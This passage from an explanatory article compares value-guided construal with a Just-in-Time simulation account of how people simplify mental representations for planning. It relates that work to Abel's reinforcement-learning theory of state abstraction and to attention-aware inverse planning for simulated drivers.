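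JIT also kept fewer objects in mind on average. In one maze the best construal contained every object, while JIT included about half of them. Value-guided construal includes more because it assumes people will carry out their plan without correcting it, which makes forgetting an obstacle disastrous. A planner who can notice the obstacle and think again only has to take a detour. In the invented maze, forgetting A would then add about six steps instead of reducing utility by about 90. Including A would still be worthwhile, but in other mazes it could be better to leave an obstacle out.

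### The falling ball

Because the two models make such similar predictions about recall in the mazes, Chen and colleagues turned to a different task. Participants saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted where it would land. On a third of the trials, they then took a memory test in which they saw one of the obstacles in its true position and in a slightly shifted one, and judged which was right. Much as it does in mazes, JIT builds its representation during the simulation. It simulates the fall with some random error in the starting position and the bounces, and adds each obstacle that the imagined ball comes close to.

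The models were again hard to tell apart in the first experiment, because their predictions correlated at 0.93. For the second, the researchers divided the ground into five buckets and built scenes for which the models' predictions differed. Half of these scenes contained an obstacle that the ball was certain to hit but that had almost no effect on where it landed. For example, the ball might strike a block near the top and bounce onto a slope that sends it to the bucket it would have reached anyway. The other scenes contained an obstacle that the ball had only about an even chance of hitting, but a hit would change which bucket it landed in.

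Value-guided construal leaves out the block in the first kind of scene and includes the obstacle in the second. JIT predicts better memory for the block, because every simulated ball hits it. People remembered the obstacles as JIT predicted. With JIT's settings unchanged from the first experiment, its predictions correlated with recall at 0.84, while those of value-guided construal correlated at −0.65. The researchers chose scenes on which the two models would make opposite predictions, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that value-guided construal is generally worse than guessing.

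Two further experiments with 100 people each make it unlikely that people remembered these obstacles only because of how the scenes looked. In one, the ball passed straight through obstacles of a certain colour, and people remembered those obstacles less well than solid ones in the same positions. In the other, swapping the entrance and exit of a teleporter changed the ball's path but hardly changed the picture. People's memory was correct 69% of the time for obstacles that the ball hit, and no better than chance for the rest.

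### A standard or a process?

Defenders of value-guided construal can reply that the version that failed was Chen and colleagues' adaptation. Ho and colleagues' model defines utility by what a plan earns, but someone predicting where a ball will land has no plan to carry out. Chen and colleagues therefore had to write a new utility, based on how closely the predictions made with a construal match those made with every object included. In the second experiment, this utility counted only the bucket. That was a natural choice, because participants had to name a bucket, but if the utility had also rewarded getting the ball's path right, the model would have included the block that the ball hits on the way.

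Memory tests may also pick up details that people considered but left out of their final representation. To find out that the block makes no difference, people probably have to imagine the ball hitting it, and they may remember it for that reason. But the 2022 paper relied on similar memory tests, so if this explanation is right, its evidence for value-guided construal in the mazes is weaker too.

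The amount of computation the search needs is less of a problem, because Ho and colleagues offered their model as a standard, not as a process. JIT could be how people get close to that standard, and it resembles Ho's suggestion of starting simple and adding details as needed. But Ho and colleagues also claimed that people's construals match the standard, and the falling-ball result counts against this, at least for predictions about moving objects. They claimed too that people simplify actively instead of noticing things as a by-product of search. JIT's success with the maze data counts against that claim, because in JIT the construal is a by-product of simulation. For planning, however, Chen and colleagues only reanalysed existing data and ran no new experiment on mazes where the two models make different predictions.

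JIT has also been tested so far in conditions that favour it. The scenes stood still and stayed in view, each had a single object to follow, and obstacles affected that object only when they were close to it, so looking one step ahead was enough. In chess, a queen on the far side of the board can ruin a move, and a player who checked only the neighbouring squares would miss it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their tasks and suggest combining the two models. They note that someone crossing their home town may recall a useful set of landmarks before setting out, and could then fill in the rest along the way.

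## How does the work relate to Abel's theory of abstraction and to the modelling of bounded agents?

Value-guided construal has roots in reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. David Abel, the second author of the *Nature* paper, wrote his doctoral dissertation in that field on how agents can simplify their world and still act well. The model has almost the same mathematical form as one of the dissertation's objectives, but it simplifies a different part of the task. Other researchers have since used the model in reverse to infer from an agent's behaviour what the agent overlooks, though so far only with simulated agents.

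### The earlier papers

The *Nature* paper's contributions statement credits Ho, Abel, Littman and Griffiths with developing the model. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths designed the experiments, and Ho ran and analysed them, so Abel's contribution was to the theory. Littman was Abel's doctoral advisor at Brown.

The same four people had already written a review, *The value of abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019). The review describes a hiker who is west of a river at sunset and wants to get back to a camp on the east side. The hiker thinks about crossing the river without planning every footstep, which takes two kinds of abstraction. State abstraction treats many situations as one, such as every spot west of the river, and temporal abstraction does the same for courses of action, such as all the ways of crossing the bridge.

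The review argues that abstractions guide exploration, reduce the computation needed for planning, and let an agent give up some performance to learn faster. For example, a hiker who learns only how to reach the river, and then follows the bank to the bridge, learns the way much faster than one who learns every shortcut, but walks further. The review reports no experiments and ends with the question of why people have the particular abstractions they do.

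A year later the group, now with Cohen, tested a related idea on people. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, start from someone packing for a flight. The traveller plans the packing in detail, but leaves the walk from airport security to the gate for later. In the model, a planner chooses how precisely to plan for each future state, and the value of the current state s is

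V(s) = max over partial plans π of [ Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − λ C(π) ]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now, including the penalty for any planning still to come. C(π) adds up, over all states, how far the planned choice of action differs from a random choice. States where the planner has decided nothing add zero. The weight λ sets how heavily planning is penalised.

In the first experiment, 50 people solved 50 mazes, and the researchers measured how long they took to make their first move. The model's planning cost predicted these times better than seven other measures, including the length of the shortest route, but on its own it accounted for only 12% of the variation between mazes. In the second experiment, with 60 people, the circle sometimes jumped to a random place in the middle of a maze. People took longer to move again when the model required more replanning. But when Ho and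 colleagues added the distance of the jump to the analysis, the test statistic for replanning fell from 24.7 to 4.8, compared with 15.8 for distance. Much of the delay may have been the time people needed to find the circle again.

The planner in the 2020 model represents the whole maze and saves effort by leaving some decisions vague. Value-guided construal instead saves effort by simplifying the representation before planning begins.

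### What Abel asks of an abstraction

In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) argues that a good abstraction should be efficient to construct, make planning or learning faster, and still allow near-optimal behaviour.

Any two of these demands are trivial to meet, but meeting all three at once is difficult. An agent that keeps every detail has nothing to construct and loses no value, but it doesn't save any time either. An agent that lumps the whole world into a single state can plan instantly, but its plans are bad. An agent could also solve the full task first and then merge all the states that call for the same action. The result is compact and leads to perfect behaviour, but the agent has already done the work that the abstraction was meant to save.

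Most of the dissertation's results on states concern state abstraction, a simple method in which a function φ assigns each state s of the real task to an abstract state φ(s). The agent sees only the abstract state, so it acts the same way in all the states that φ merges. Abel's example is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. Only the distance along the hallway matters, so an agent can merge all squares that are equally far along. If the hallway is 5 squares wide and 20 long, this reduces 100 states to 20.

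In the hallway, merging costs nothing. In most tasks no two states are exactly alike, so Abel asks how much an agent can lose by merging states that are merely similar. Let Q\*(s, a) be what an agent earns by taking action a in state s and following the best plan from then on. Suppose φ merges two states only if their Q\* values differ by at most ε for every action. The agent then finds the best plan for the simplified task and carries it out in the real one. From any starting state, its loss compared with the best possible plan is at most

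2ε · RMax / (1 − γ)²

RMax is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. In the proof, merging shifts the agent's estimate of an action's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate one action and underrate another, so the action it picks can be worse than the best one by up to twice that amount. It may make such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

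The guarantee is weak when the agent looks far ahead. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the discount factor of 0.99 used in the maze studies, the bound is 20,000ε. No plan can earn more than 100 in total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005. Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. In Taxi, a standard test task, Abel found that setting ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value, but larger settings reduced performance.

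Finding the smallest such abstraction is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large task. One difficulty is that state 1 may be close enough to state 2 to merge, and state 2 to state 3, while states 1 and 3 are too far apart. Abel avoids this by dividing the range of Q\* values into intervals of equal width and merging states whose values fall in the same intervals. This method is fast, and the bound keeps its form, with the interval width replacing ε.

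But the agent still has to solve the task to get the Q\* values it needs. Abel therefore considers agents that face a long series of related tasks. Such an agent can solve a sample of them, work out which states it can usually merge, and use the result in later tasks. The work of building the abstraction is then spread over the whole series.

### Trading compression against value

Abel also treats abstraction as a form of data compression. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, asks how short a message can be if the receiver tolerates a given amount of error. In Abel's version, the length of the message becomes the number of abstract states, and the error becomes the value an agent loses compared with an expert. The aim is to find the φ that minimises

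J(φ) = |S_φ| + β · E[ V_expert(s) − V_φ(s) ]

|S_φ| is the number of abstract states, V_expert(s) is what the expert earns from state s, and V_φ(s) is what the best plan available under the abstraction earns. The average, E, is over the states the expert visits. A small β favours compression and a large one favours performance. Abel's algorithm minimises an upper bound on this quantity and may settle on a solution that is only locally the best.

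Abel ran the algorithm on a grid of 11 by 11 squares divided into four rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. With β at 0, it merged the whole grid into one state and lost about 0.45 in value. Two abstract states were enough to do nearly as well as the expert. With β at 1, it produced four, roughly one for each direction of movement. A learning agent given this abstraction did better over its first 100 attempts than agents with finer or coarser ones. Over 1,000 attempts, an agent that kept every square separate overtook all the others. Simplification therefore helped most when experience was scarce, as argued in the 2019 review.

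### Merging states and dropping causes

Value-guided construal fits the same template. It favours the construal c with the highest behavioural utility minus cost, U(π_c) − |c|. The value of the best possible plan from the start, V\*(s0), is fixed for any given maze, so the same construal also minimises

|c| + [ V\*(s0) − U(π_c) ]

This has the form of Abel's objective with β set to 1. The differences lie in what each term measures.

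| | Abel's compression objective | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent gives up | Distinctions between states | Cause-effect relationships |
| Measure of complexity | Number of abstract states | Number of relationships kept |
| Weight on lost value | Adjustable | Fixed at 1 |
| Where the loss counts | Averaged over states an expert visits | From one starting state |
| Plan used to measure the loss | Best plan the abstraction can express | Best plan in the simplified world |

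The last row matters most. A construal keeps every square of the maze separate, so the planner can still express any plan, including the best one. By the measure in Abel's objective, even an empty construal would lose nothing. In the invented maze from the first section, however, someone with an empty construal gets stuck. Merging states does harm when it forces an agent to act alike in situations that need different actions. Dropping a cause does harm by giving the planner false expectations, so Ho and colleagues had to score the plan that a person would actually make. (The bound on merging similar states is closer to their approach, since it also concerns the plan an agent computes in the simplified task.)

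### Does value-guided construal meet the three demands?

The construal model does well at preserving near-optimal behaviour. The full maze is one of the available construals and scores V\*(s0) − N, where N is the number of obstacles. The best construal must score at least as much, so the value it loses can't exceed the number of obstacles it leaves out. With seven obstacles, that is at most seven points, or slightly more than seven extra steps. This guarantee covers only the best construal, and only from the start for which the planner chose it, whereas Abel's bound holds from every state. In the invented maze, a walker who set off from beside obstacle B using a construal that contained only A could walk straight into B.

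It is less clear that a construal makes planning faster, and the model's cost term doesn't measure planning time. Abel often uses the number of states as a stand-in for planning time. By that standard a construal of a maze saves no time, because the grid stays the same size. A method that works through every square, like the one Ho and colleagues used for their calculations, does about as much work with one obstacle as with seven. A person who imagines routes one at a time may save more, since there are fewer dead ends to explore.

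Ignoring objects could shrink the planning problem much more in tasks where the objects move. If each of five cars could be in any of 20 places, there would be 3.2 million combinations, and ignoring three of the cars would leave 400. The obstacles in the maze experiments were fixed, so the experiments tested the theory where its practical advantage is smallest.

The 2022 paper leaves open the demand for efficient construction. Its procedure of trying every construal resembles Abel's agent that solves the task first and simplifies afterwards. The Just-in-Time model is one proposal for building a construal with less computation. Another approach would be to learn from earlier tasks what usually matters, as Abel's agents do.

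More recent work on algorithms suggests starting with a coarse picture and refining it. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, addresses the question of when an agent should add detail. He proves that an agent's error in estimating the value of states is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error reflects how far the agent still is from solving the simplified task, and the abstraction error reflects what the simplification distorts. While the learning error is larger, more practice with the coarse representation helps. Once the learning error has shrunk to the size of the abstraction error, further practice gains little, and the agent should switch to a finer representation.

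Rosas compresses actions as well as states, and measures distortion by comparing their rewards and consequences, so the method needs no expert to imitate. In small simulated tasks, it achieved near-optimal performance with much less information about states and actions. The rule resembles Ho's suggestion that people start simple. But an agent must already know a good deal about the detailed task to estimate how much a simplification distorts it, so the rule doesn't fully solve the problem of how to construct one. Rosas also tested the rule on algorithms, not people.

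### Inferring what someone overlooks

If people plan with simplified representations, anyone trying to understand their behaviour has to allow for that. Inverse reinforcement learning, a common way to infer what people want, looks for the rewards that would make their actions close to optimal, on the assumption that they take the whole situation into account. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), including Ho, drop this assumption in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They aim to help automated systems, such as those in cars, deal with people whose attention is limited.

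Suppose a driver crosses a patch of ice next to some parked cars. The driver may have overlooked the ice, or may have considered it and not minded the risk of a collision. A method that adjusts only the rewards can represent only the second explanation. It would then predict that the same driver will be careless around parked cars on a dry road, which would be wrong if the driver had overlooked the ice.

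Banerjee and colleagues define a construal as a set of objects and assume that the driver acts as if the other objects weren't there. Two situations that differ only in the ignored objects look the same to the driver, so in this version a construal is also a state abstraction in Abel's sense. But an agent that merges states averages over them, so it would expect a road that is sometimes icy to be slippery some of the time, whereas a driver who ignores ice expects the road to be dry.

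The researchers then add a bias, H, to the value of representation (VOR):

P(C | s) ∝ exp( VOR(s, C) + H(s, C) )

The bias represents habits of attention that don't depend on the task. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota might look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California might not. To estimate a driver's biases, the method takes each possible construal and multiplies the probability that the driver would form it by the probability that the resulting plan would produce the observed moves. The sum of these products is the probability of the observed moves given a set of biases, and the method searches for the biases that make it highest.

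The first test used a small grid in which a simulated car earns 100 points for reaching its goal. It loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty, but the car slips sideways on it with a probability of 0.4. In one scene with two patches of ice, a driver with no bias against noticing ice avoided both. A driver with a moderate bias crossed the first patch but not the second, and one with a strong bias crossed both and risked hitting the parked cars.

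Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different combinations of three biases. They recorded five trips per driver in each of 25 scenes and tried to recover the biases from the trips alone. They recovered a bias to ignore parked cars, which is the more dangerous oversight, less accurately than a bias to ignore cones. A driver who crashes into an overlooked parked car ends up about 200 points worse off than one who reaches the goal, so a bias worth 10 points hardly ever changes what the driver attends to. When a parked car is nowhere near a sensible route, ignoring it doesn't change the driver's behaviour either.

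The researchers also report that inverse reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to recover the behaviour of drivers with limited attention. They then applied their method to more realistic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Planning separately for every construal would have taken too much computation, so they trained one neural network to drive and hid objects from it to imitate a driver who ignores them.

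All the drivers in these tests were simulated, including those in the Waymo scenes, and they formed construals exactly as the method assumes. The tests are therefore a best case, because real drivers may form construals differently. If attention spills over to neighbouring objects, as da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found in mazes, the method could wrongly infer a lasting habit from the effect of an object's position. The simulated drivers also kept the same construal for a whole trip, while a person who starts to skid will probably notice the ice.
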